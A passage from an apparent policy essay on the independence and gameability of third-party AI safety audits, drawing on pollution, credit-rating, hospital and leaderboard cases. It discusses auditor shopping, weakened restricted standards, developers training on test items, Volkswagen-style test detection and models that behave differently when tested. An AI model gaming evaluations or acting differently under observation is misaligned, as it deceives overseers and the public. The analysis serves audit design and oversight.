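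Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. They have weaker evidence on two parts. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately if they had recently had a client backchecked, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

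The researchers argue that each part would have been weaker without the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. Without backchecks, a plant could have paid its assigned auditor a bribe on top of the higher fee. At the old prices, randomly assigned auditors would not have had enough money to take the measurements.

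As a rough illustration, suppose an AI auditor hopes for $5 million of future work from a developer, and a critical report would cut its chance of getting that work from 90 to 40 per cent. A critical report would then cost the auditor $2.5 million on average. Suppose also that an auditor exposed for writing a lenient report would lose $20 million of business from other clients. An auditor that cared only about money would be lenient unless the chance of exposure was more than one in eight.

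Random assignment removes the $2.5 million cost of honesty because the developer no longer decides who gets the next job. Backchecks make dishonest audits more likely to be exposed, and paying auditors for accuracy rewards honesty directly. Most auditors care about more than money, but developers that choose their own auditors can drop the scrupulous ones, so the market could become more lenient even if no individual auditor did.

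If this account is right, bias should grow with the amount of business at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of companies whose credit was rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose. Nobody assigned the agencies at random, so other differences between them could be part of the explanation.

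### Shopping among honest auditors

A developer that chooses its auditor can get a flattering result even if every auditor is honest. The model that complies with 3 per cent of hazardous requests has about a one-in-fifty chance of passing the 300-prompt test. If the developer privately commissions the same test from five auditors, each with its own prompts, the chance that at least one passes the model is nearly one in ten. The developer can then publish the pass and withhold the other four reports. In credit ratings this is called rating shopping.

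The more auditors disagree, the more a developer gains by shopping for a favorable one. Shopping is of little use for a simple measurement such as the weight of a parcel, because every auditor will get nearly the same answer. But evaluators judging whether a model is secretly working against its developer could reach very different conclusions because, as Cotra argued, the field has no settled methods for measuring this. A developer therefore has the most to gain from shopping on some of the most important questions.

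Paying auditors in advance only partly removes their incentive to please the client. In 2008, according to Duflo and colleagues, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment for ratings. An agency paid in advance doesn't have to please the client to collect its fee. But the client can still get ratings from several agencies and publish only the best one, and it can hire a different agency next time.

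Readers could allow for shopping for a favorable audit if they knew about every audit a developer commissioned. OpenAI named its four assessors before most of their findings were due, so people would notice if a promised report never appeared. If a developer announced an audit only after passing it, people would have no way to notice a missing report. A developer could easily announce the auditor, the subject and the expected date of the report at the start.

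### When access is the reward

Many AI evaluators take no money from the companies they evaluate, but they can still face pressure. Under an unpaid agreement, METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and published a summary in September 2026 (METR, 2026). Anthropic could nevertheless review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

METR got most of its evidence from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Its own tests relied on ten business days of access to the model. If Anthropic had refused to cooperate, METR could have evaluated very little before the release.

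For an organisation that exists to study the most capable models, next year's access may matter as much as next year's fee does to a consulting firm. Access could affect the evaluator's reputation, its donations and its ability to do work that its staff think is important. An evaluator could feel this pressure without any threat from a developer, if it noticed that companies invite the less troublesome groups back.

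An evaluator like Accenture also has a fee to lose. Anthropic said that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and Accenture is so large that one evaluation contract is unlikely to make much difference to it. The contract could matter much more to Faculty, the part of Accenture that does the work, and to the managers responsible for it. A consulting firm may also have other reasons to stay on good terms with an AI developer, for example if it earns money helping clients use the developer's products.

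*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets a stricter test. The Forum is a group of twelve organisations that evaluate AI or work on its oversight. Under the letter's conditions, AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, or have "other significant commercial business" with them. Evaluators should also refuse any payment that depends on their findings. The rule on other business matters most for large audit firms, because a large firm might not depend on its audit fee but could still earn a great deal from other business with the company.

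### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum's main standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025 and sets the minimum conditions that Transluce plans to use to document its work at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators are largely writing the rules for their own profession. This is common in a young profession, but it makes outside criticism especially useful.

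AEF-1 has at least three requirements that bear on independence:

- Under section 2.2, the company that provides the system must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Under section 2.3, the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice.
- Under section 2.4, the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist asks, among other things, about competitors' equity stakes and whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors.

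Payment by the developer seems compatible with AEF-1 if the evaluator discloses it. Transluce designed its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to be consistent with section 2.3. The policy allows paid evaluations but commits Transluce to disclosing them. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when the policy was last updated. The policy rules out funding that would give the funder editorial control or forbid any area of research.

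In its September letter, the Forum goes further on method and publication, asking evaluators to be open about their methods, access and terms. It asks companies to redact only for a fixed period and only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy. It also asks companies to bring in several evaluators and to let these evaluators report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This could partly protect against a lenient auditor, since a second evaluator might publicly reach a different conclusion.

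### Bak-Coleman's objections

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the most detailed criticism of these arrangements, argues that many of the Forum's members have financial and staff ties to the AI industry and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and had run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

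People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. This led to a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, about gaps in the standard itself.

The checklist's employment question covers only whether staff work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

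Bak-Coleman gives three examples of evaluators with ties to the company they evaluated. A co-author of a Transluce report on OpenAI's GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI, which lists this person as a contributor to its own report on the model. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the AEF-1 checklist in that report does not mention the earlier job. One of the evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

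The job talks are the most troubling of the three, because the evaluator's future pay could have depended on Anthropic's goodwill. But Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR apparently disclosed the talks even though the checklist did not require it. A less candid evaluator could have omitted them and still answered the checklist question correctly.

The conflict matters more because readers could check little of that assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR described the important redactions as far as it could, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers had to trust the evaluators to choose sensibly between those interpretations, so they would want to know if an evaluator hoped to work for Anthropic.

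Section 2.2 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but apparently doesn't bar its rivals from doing so. An evaluator controlled by OpenAI could therefore assess Anthropic, as long as it disclosed any stake OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake.

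A rival's influence could make an evaluator too harsh instead of too lenient, and could give it a reason to share what it learned with the rival. In similar cases, the rules American heart associations use for writing medical guidelines let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and takes donations from a charity run by their father, an investor in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at the company. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts presumably would, but people who fill in a checklist tend to disclose only what it asks about.

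Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. However, Transluce discloses that 6 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and it received nothing from the companies themselves.

These donors didn't hire Transluce and have no say over its findings. But they can decide whether to give again, and many presumably own shares in the company they work for. A damaging report about Anthropic could make some of Transluce's largest supporters poorer. Transluce publishes the percentages, so readers can at least take this into account when it writes about either company.

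Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's fear that it will not be invited back after a critical report. The Forum addresses part of this problem in its letter by asking companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings and calling for funding that would continue after such findings. But a company could decline to renew an agreement and give another reason, such as a change in priorities, and the evaluator would find it very hard to prove retaliation.

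Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 lends an appearance of independence to "clearly captured evaluations". The examples show relationships that could bias an evaluator, but none shows that a finding changed as a result, so they don't establish that the evaluations were captured. In its October review, METR called Anthropic's argument on misalignment far from adequate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR writes whatever Anthropic wants.

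In Gujarat, the researchers could prove bias because they had a second reading from the same chimney. Nobody has published an equivalent for AI evaluations, so we don't know how often these relationships affect the results. The gaps in the checklist are still worth closing, and the Forum would need only a few extra lines to ask about the previous four years, pending job offers and close relatives.

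### Cooling-off periods and the shortage of auditors

Disclosure lets readers discount a biased report, but it doesn't stop the bias. Brundage and colleagues would therefore add cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. If evaluators had to wait two years before joining a company they had audited, a job offer made during the audit would be worth much less to them. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and they call for urgent work on ways to reduce auditors' financial dependence on their clients.

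Independence is difficult because few people can do this work and few companies need it. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped to write the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, and those three organisations are now assessing OpenAI. Many of the people who best understand how a frontier model is trained learned it by working at one of the companies, and a strict four-year ban would exclude a lot of them. Requiring auditors to disclose past jobs, and keeping them off an audit if they are discussing a future job with the company, would exclude far fewer.

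An auditor with so few potential clients can't easily avoid depending on each of them. Six companies made the accord's December commitments. If an auditor worked only for those six and earned the same from each, every client would provide a sixth of its income. Losing one would hurt, and the other five would probably hear why. A large firm with clients in many industries would be less dependent, but it would also be more likely to have other business with the developer.

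The shortage of qualified auditors may get worse at first. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If the requirements take effect before there are enough qualified auditors, companies will have to use whoever is available, including newcomers who badly need their first client. Brundage and colleagues list growing quickly without losing quality among the field's most urgent challenges.

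### Who else could pay?

Donations have paid for much of the independent assessment work so far. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes them as unpredictable and too small to support the assessments needed. It proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a shared fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry association, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money.

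A shared fund would weaken the link between an auditor's fee and the company it audits, but its value would depend heavily on who chose the auditors. Duflo and colleagues considered a central pool for audits in Gujarat and thought it would probably not work if plants could still pick their auditors, since they would still shop for favourable ones. A fund governed by the companies could also become reluctant to support an evaluator that several of them disliked. To reduce this danger, the forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that no evaluator should rely on a single funder and that AI companies should hold no board seats.

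The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. That body could also assign auditors to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Full random assignment would be difficult in AI, because a team that specialises in biological weapons can't replace one that studies deception. But the body could choose at random among the teams qualified for each subject, or let a developer reject only one candidate. Even if a developer could choose between two teams, it would be less able to reward leniency than it is now.

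### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with several tiers and special endorsements. The European Commission's AI Office addresses similar issues in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but the Gujarat case suggests it may not do much more. Auditors there had relevant degrees and regularly renewed their certification, yet they filed false readings on a large scale. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly looked at them, so the auditors had little reason to fear losing their certificates.

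The threat of losing accreditation deters false reports only if somebody is likely to find them. Brundage and colleagues would give the job of finding them to a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. Congress created that board in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, and it decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The AI body would need final government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

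To match the Gujarat backchecks, this body would have to repeat some audits itself or hire another team to do it. On Brundage and colleagues' estimates, repeating one in five of the cheapest audits would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost, which is small next to what a frontier developer spends on computing. Getting access would probably be harder than paying for the repeat audits, because the developer would have to keep the same version of the model and the relevant records available and let in a second group of outsiders that it had not chosen.

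### How a restricted standard makes leniency safer

The trial could expose false reports because everyone knew the legal limit. If the limit had been secret, an outsider would have seen nothing strange about all those readings just below it.

An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to help a plant had to record a false reading, because auditors could not change the law. An AI auditor with a restricted standard may be able to change the standard instead. In the 300-prompt test, it could lower the pass mark from 297 refusals to 285, or count a warning followed by half the recipe as a refusal, and then report the result truthfully. A backcheck of the measurements would find nothing wrong, because a second team repeating the test under the same standard would get the same pass.

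The earlier calculation changes a great deal if outsiders can't read the standard, because the chance that anyone will expose a lenient one might fall to 1 per cent. The auditor's expected loss from leniency would then be $200,000, while honesty would still cost it $2.5 million. If somebody did find out, the auditor could also defend itself more easily, because it could present a low pass mark as a difference of professional opinion, whereas a false reading is fraud.

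A standard can also weaken without any dishonesty. Developers will object to some of the criteria, and often they will be right. One might point out that the auditor has counted a question about cleaning with bleach as a request for chemical weapons, and the auditor will correct the mistake. But nobody outside the audit can object to the criteria that are too easy. After several audits, the standard may be much weaker even if every correction was reasonable.

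A restricted standard also makes it easier to shop for an auditor. A developer could ask several auditors what they require before hiring one. The public would see only that an accredited auditor had passed the model, whichever auditor the developer chose. A strict auditor would lose business without gaining a better reputation, since its passes would look the same as other auditors' passes.

If an auditor has good reasons not to publish its whole standard, an overseer of auditors could still read it. The overseer would also need every earlier version and the developer's comments, to see which criteria had become easier and who had asked for the change. It could also check whether the auditor demanded less from its largest client than from the others. This would restore some of the risk that a lenient auditor would be exposed, provided the AI companies did not choose or pay the overseer.

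## What do organisations do when they know the test in advance?

Even a fully independent auditor may get a misleading result if the developer knows in advance when a test will happen, what it will measure, or both. The best evidence on how organisations use this knowledge comes mostly from outside AI, where researchers could compare the official result with a second measurement that the organisation did not control.

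### Air monitors with a public calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in the air and penalises counties that exceed the limits. A monitor costs about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day, so the EPA lets many sites use the six-day schedule. It publishes each year's monitoring dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used daily satellite readings to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013.

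At sites monitored one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Neither weather nor commuting follows a six-day cycle, so it is hard to explain the gap except by people responding to the monitoring schedule. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit. When the EPA's network lost 490 of the six-day sites, the gap around them closed.

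The gap varied a lot around the average. Counties with clean air had none, but it exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit. The gap seems to have come from cutting pollution on monitored days, not from moving it to other days. Local governments probably helped by issuing warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, which they were 10 per cent more likely to do on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings.

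The monitors were accurate, and the air really was cleaner on the days they measured it, but it would be a mistake to assume the other five days were the same. At sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 per cent between monitored and unmonitored days, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Measuring twice as often may therefore remove most of the problem.

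An AI developer also knows when embedded evaluators will arrive. OpenAI, for example, could make its monitoring work especially well during Transluce's visit. Records of a training run that finished months earlier are harder to improve, which supports METR's plan to examine old transcripts and saved versions of a model.

Records can have gaps, however. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors for signs that officials had shut them down at convenient times, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor who asks for a year of logs should therefore also ask about any missing days.

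### Hospital inspections without warning

Surprise inspections stop organisations from preparing for a known date, but people can still change what they do once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, visits unannounced every 18 to 36 months, according to *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A bad inspection can damage a hospital's reputation or end its accreditation.

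*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it, using data from 2008 to 2012. Healthcare Dive gives the death rates within 30 days as 7.03 per cent for inspection weeks and 7.21 per cent for the others, or about one fewer death for every 560 patients. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the rates were 5.93 and 6.41 per cent.

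Hospitals could have lowered their death rates during inspections by turning away very sick patients, but the number of admissions did not change significantly. In Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), Jena, a co-author and physician, called an inspection "an enormous fire drill", and had thought the distraction might make care worse. It is still unclear what staff did differently. Preventable pressure ulcers and non-fatal cardiac arrests were no less common, and the drop in preventable surgical complications was small.

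The inspectors were examining safety procedures rather than death rates, so patients apparently benefited in a way that nobody was measuring. But the benefit was temporary. If the hospitals could do this for a week, they could presumably have done more of it all year, and an inspector who assumed that the week was typical would have overrated them. An unannounced visit to an AI developer would have the same limitation. Engineers might read every alert from a monitoring system while evaluators are in the building, then go back to reading one in ten after the evaluators leave.

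### A scoring rule that people could read

A restricted standard shows the developer what the auditor will count, which is more useful than knowing the date of the audit. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi that tested what people do with this kind of knowledge. Lenders in Kenya use phone data to decide how much to lend, so borrowers have a reason to work out which habits improve their score. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what the data suggested about them.

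In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app classified them as high earners. The researchers told some participants only this, and also showed others the formula, which might subtract a shilling for every ten texts and add five for every ten calls. The online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), describes sliders that let the participants who saw the formula check what they would earn by changing their habits.

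People who knew only the goal often guessed wrong. Across all the rules, their behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5 per cent of the researchers' estimates, compared with 75.4 per cent when people saw the formula. Most of the individual estimates were imprecise, but disclosing the formula clearly made the payments less accurate. The typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid given their true characteristics rose by 23 per cent, from $3.78 to $4.64.

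Some habits are much easier to fake than others. In the researchers' model, a person changes a habit by an amount equal to the reward for each unit divided by a measure of how costly the habit is to change:

change in behaviour = reward per action ÷ cost of changing it

The formula for high earners paid 0.625 cents for each call. Calls had a cost measure of 0.48, so the model predicts about 1.3 extra calls a week. The formula also deducted 0.395 cents for each text. Texts had a cost measure of only 0.035, so people would send about 11 fewer, and the number of texts would then reveal very little about income.

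The researchers also built formulas that allowed for this. Their version for high earners cut the penalty on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters but left the reward for calls almost unchanged. When they disclosed these formulas, the error was $4.13, which was 9.3 per cent higher than when they kept the ordinary formulas hidden. An auditor could similarly give less weight to whatever a developer can change most easily without making its model safer.

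The 23 per cent figure should not be applied to AI. The formulas were poor predictors to begin with, and participants had only a week to respond and a few dollars to gain. An AI developer has far more time, skill and money. On the other hand, participants in Nairobi could not become high earners in a week by making more calls, so the experiment left almost no room for an honest response, whereas a developer that reads a safety standard can try to meet it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren and colleagues make the same exception for exams, which may lead students to study.

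The formula became less accurate because the people it scored had seen it. Showing it to others in Nairobi would not have reduced its accuracy further unless they also planned to use the app. Showing a standard only to the audited firm likewise gives it to the party with the most reason to game it.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Zou cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case where a polluter could anticipate when a regulator would measure it. Laboratory tests put cars through a standard driving routine. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised these conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the same cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

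Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed it, however honest the laboratory. Some AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, even if nobody at the company intended them to.

### FrontierMath and a test that its funder could read

Knowing the test in advance is a problem for AI benchmarks too. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Most were unpublished so that models could not train on them. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and Epoch's original announcement did not mention this.

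Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, Epoch said that its agreement had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

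No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke that promise. But people who read the score in December could not tell how much they were relying on the promise, and before the disclosure they would not have known it existed. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI benefited from having them, because reading them shows which kinds of mathematics will matter.

Epoch then clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and said it would withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI. If a model did much better on the other 250 than on these 50, that would be a reason to suspect it had learned from the solutions. Epoch itself also runs models on the benchmark, and when it added a harder set in 2025, it withheld part of that set from OpenAI. These changes make OpenAI's promise partly checkable, though they don't make Epoch independent of OpenAI's money.

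When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it scored about 10 per cent. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let the earlier model use more computing power, and Epoch used a newer version of the problem set. Any of these could have lowered the score, so the result does not prove cheating. A retest is much more informative if the model and the conditions stay the same.

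### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests. Developers can't see the prompts in advance, but they can enter unreleased models under false names to find out how the models perform.

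*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from the Arena leaderboard covering 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the separate image leaderboard, and that Google tested 10. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but anyone could check much of the evidence.

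The advantage of private testing is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A company that published only the higher score would look better in both cases, although in the first case it had not improved its model.

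The size of this advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for testing 10 versions in one place, and at about 50 points for testing 20 in another. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, fairly objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of winning from 50 to just under 52 per cent. It also points out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

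Choosing the best score can still inflate a result when the margins of error overlap, because each margin describes a single attempt rather than the best of many. The identical copies' scores had margins of about 21 points in either direction. A company that entered 27 identical copies with margins that wide and published only the best score should expect to gain about 20 points from luck. Collecting more votes would narrow the margins and reduce the gain, and rescoring the chosen copy on an entirely new set of votes would remove it.

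New votes would not remove the advantage of choosing a version that people really prefer. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences. They are right if the developer wants to win more votes. But readers often treat the ranking as a measure of general ability, and a model can win votes with a friendlier style without solving problems any better.

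In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the version that Meta had made available for download. The original score was for a different model from the one people could download.

Developers can also train on the data they collect from Arena. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts similar to the questions people ask on Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent but brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators replied that an AI model, rather than human voters, judges ArenaHard, so the gain might be smaller on the real leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on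 one kind of test without improving much on others.

The operators also denied favouring large companies. They said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that their policy had been public since March 2024, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in the months they examined and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Even a public policy may favour larger companies if only they have the staff to use it.

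Arena has since changed some of its rules. On 18 September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label for models tested anonymously before release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that publishes a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the score if the models differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or hide the result.

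Developers can still test several unreleased versions, receive the scores privately and withdraw any they dislike. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested limiting developers to three versions at a time, but the rules include neither. New votes correct for lucky scores, but readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. If AI developers provide much of that revenue, Arena has a financial reason to keep private testing attractive.

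### Three explanations for a better score

When a developer knows a test in advance, its score can rise because the model improved overall, because the model improved only on the tested items, or because the developer published only its best result. The developer may not know which happened, particularly if one team trained the model and another chose which results to publish.

Suppose the chatbot from the 300-prompt test refuses 298 hazardous requests and passes. A second auditor then writes 300 new prompts under the same standard, and the model refuses only 291. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would do this badly less than once in 200 tests. If the new prompts were no harder than the old ones, the first result almost certainly overstated how reliably the model refuses hazardous requests, but the second test doesn't show why.

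The developer may have trained the model on the original prompts or very similar ones, or it may have tried many versions. If each of 27 versions had a one-in-fifty chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass was about 40 per cent. The auditor can't distinguish between these explanations without knowing how many versions the developer tested.

| Why the score rose | What happens on new prompts | What a complete list of tests shows |
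| --- | --- | --- |
| The model became safer | The score holds up | No pile of unpublished failures |
| The model improved only on the tested prompts | The score falls | No pile of unpublished failures |
| The company published its luckiest result | The score usually falls | Many unpublished failures |

More than one explanation may be true at once. A company might make its model somewhat safer, train it on familiar prompts and then pick the best of ten versions. Testing the model on new prompts would still show roughly how much of the improvement was real, which is what most readers need to know. The list of tests helps the auditor prevent the same thing from happening again. It should come from the auditor or whoever runs the test, since a company that hides bad results could also leave them off its list.

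New prompts can miss the same problems as the old ones if they follow the same standard. Suppose the standard covers only requests in English. A developer could train its model to refuse hazardous requests in English, and the model would do well on any number of new English prompts. But it might still explain how to make a nerve agent to someone who asked in Swahili. Somebody would have to test what the standard leaves out to discover this, just as researchers had to test Volkswagen's cars outside the laboratory.

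If the standard is public, an outside researcher can see that it covers only English and try Swahili first. If the standard is restricted, researchers have to guess where the gaps are, and they might spend their time on long conversations or misspelled words that it already covers well.

Advance knowledge can also lead to real repairs. If the standard included Swahili, a developer that had never thought of it might discover that its model answered dangerous questions in Swahili, and fix the problem in every language it could test. The factories in Gujarat had always known the legal limits on pollution, and the dirtiest ones still cut their emissions once auditors began to report honestly. Without advance knowledge, the AI developer might have learned about the Swahili problem only from a failed audit, after people had already been using the model.

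## Should the auditor hide the standard from the developer as well?

If developers can game a standard they have read, an auditor might do better to show it to nobody. Economists have studied similar choices in schools, on roads and in banks. Across their models, secrecy can prevent gaming, but it can also give people too little reason to prepare, or make them so cautious that they avoid useful things. The effect of secrecy depends heavily on which part of the standard the auditor hides.

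### Ten topics and two tests

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, starts from the worry that students facing an important exam will learn only what is on it. Lazear compares the school to a police force with too few officers to watch every road. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their locations secret, drivers face a small risk on every road, and may either slow down everywhere or decide that the risk is too small to bother about.

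The same thing can happen in an AI audit. Suppose an auditor has a list of ten hazardous topics but can afford to test a chatbot on only two. Making the chatbot safe on one topic costs the developer $1 million. The developer has $10 million for this work but would rather keep it. It pays a penalty for each topic on which the auditor tests the chatbot and finds it unsafe.

If the auditor announces the two topics, the developer will fix both as long as the penalty is more than $1 million, and it will ignore the other eight. If the auditor keeps its choice secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of being chosen, so fixing a topic pays only if the penalty is more than $5 million.

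| Penalty for each unsafe topic | Topics fixed if the auditor announces its choice | Topics fixed if the choice is secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $3 million | 2 | 0 |
| $10 million | 2 | 10 |

Secrecy is much better with a $10 million penalty, but if the penalty is $3 million, leaving a topic unsafe costs the developer only $600,000 on average, so it fixes nothing and pays the penalty when caught. If the developer had only $6 million to spend, it could fix at most six topics, however large the penalty.

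The auditor can also announce part of its plan. With the $3 million penalty, it could name five topics and say that it will test two of them. Each would have a two-in-five chance of being tested, so leaving one unsafe would cost $1.2 million on average, and the developer would fix all five. If the auditor named six topics, the average cost would fall to $1 million, and the developer would no longer gain anything by fixing them. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) similarly conclude in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that occasional periods of intense police surveillance can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. An auditor could name five different topics the next year, and if the earlier repairs lasted, the developer would have fixed all ten.

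Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements of a test to students who find learning hard. The equivalent of such a student is an AI developer that finds safety work expensive compared with the penalty for failing. The White House accord sets no penalty for failing an audit, so a secret standard might give developers little reason to prepare. An auditor with so little power may do better to say exactly what it will test and accept that developers will neglect the rest.

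Bad publicity could substitute for a fine, but it works better if the public can read the standard. "The model failed to refuse requests for nerve agents" is a much more embarrassing headline than "the model did not meet criterion 4".

### How secrecy can make banks too cautious

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) runs a yearly stress test to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and uses the results to help decide how much capital they need. Banks have long complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still unexpectedly fail the test, because the Fed did not fully reveal the models it used to estimate their losses.

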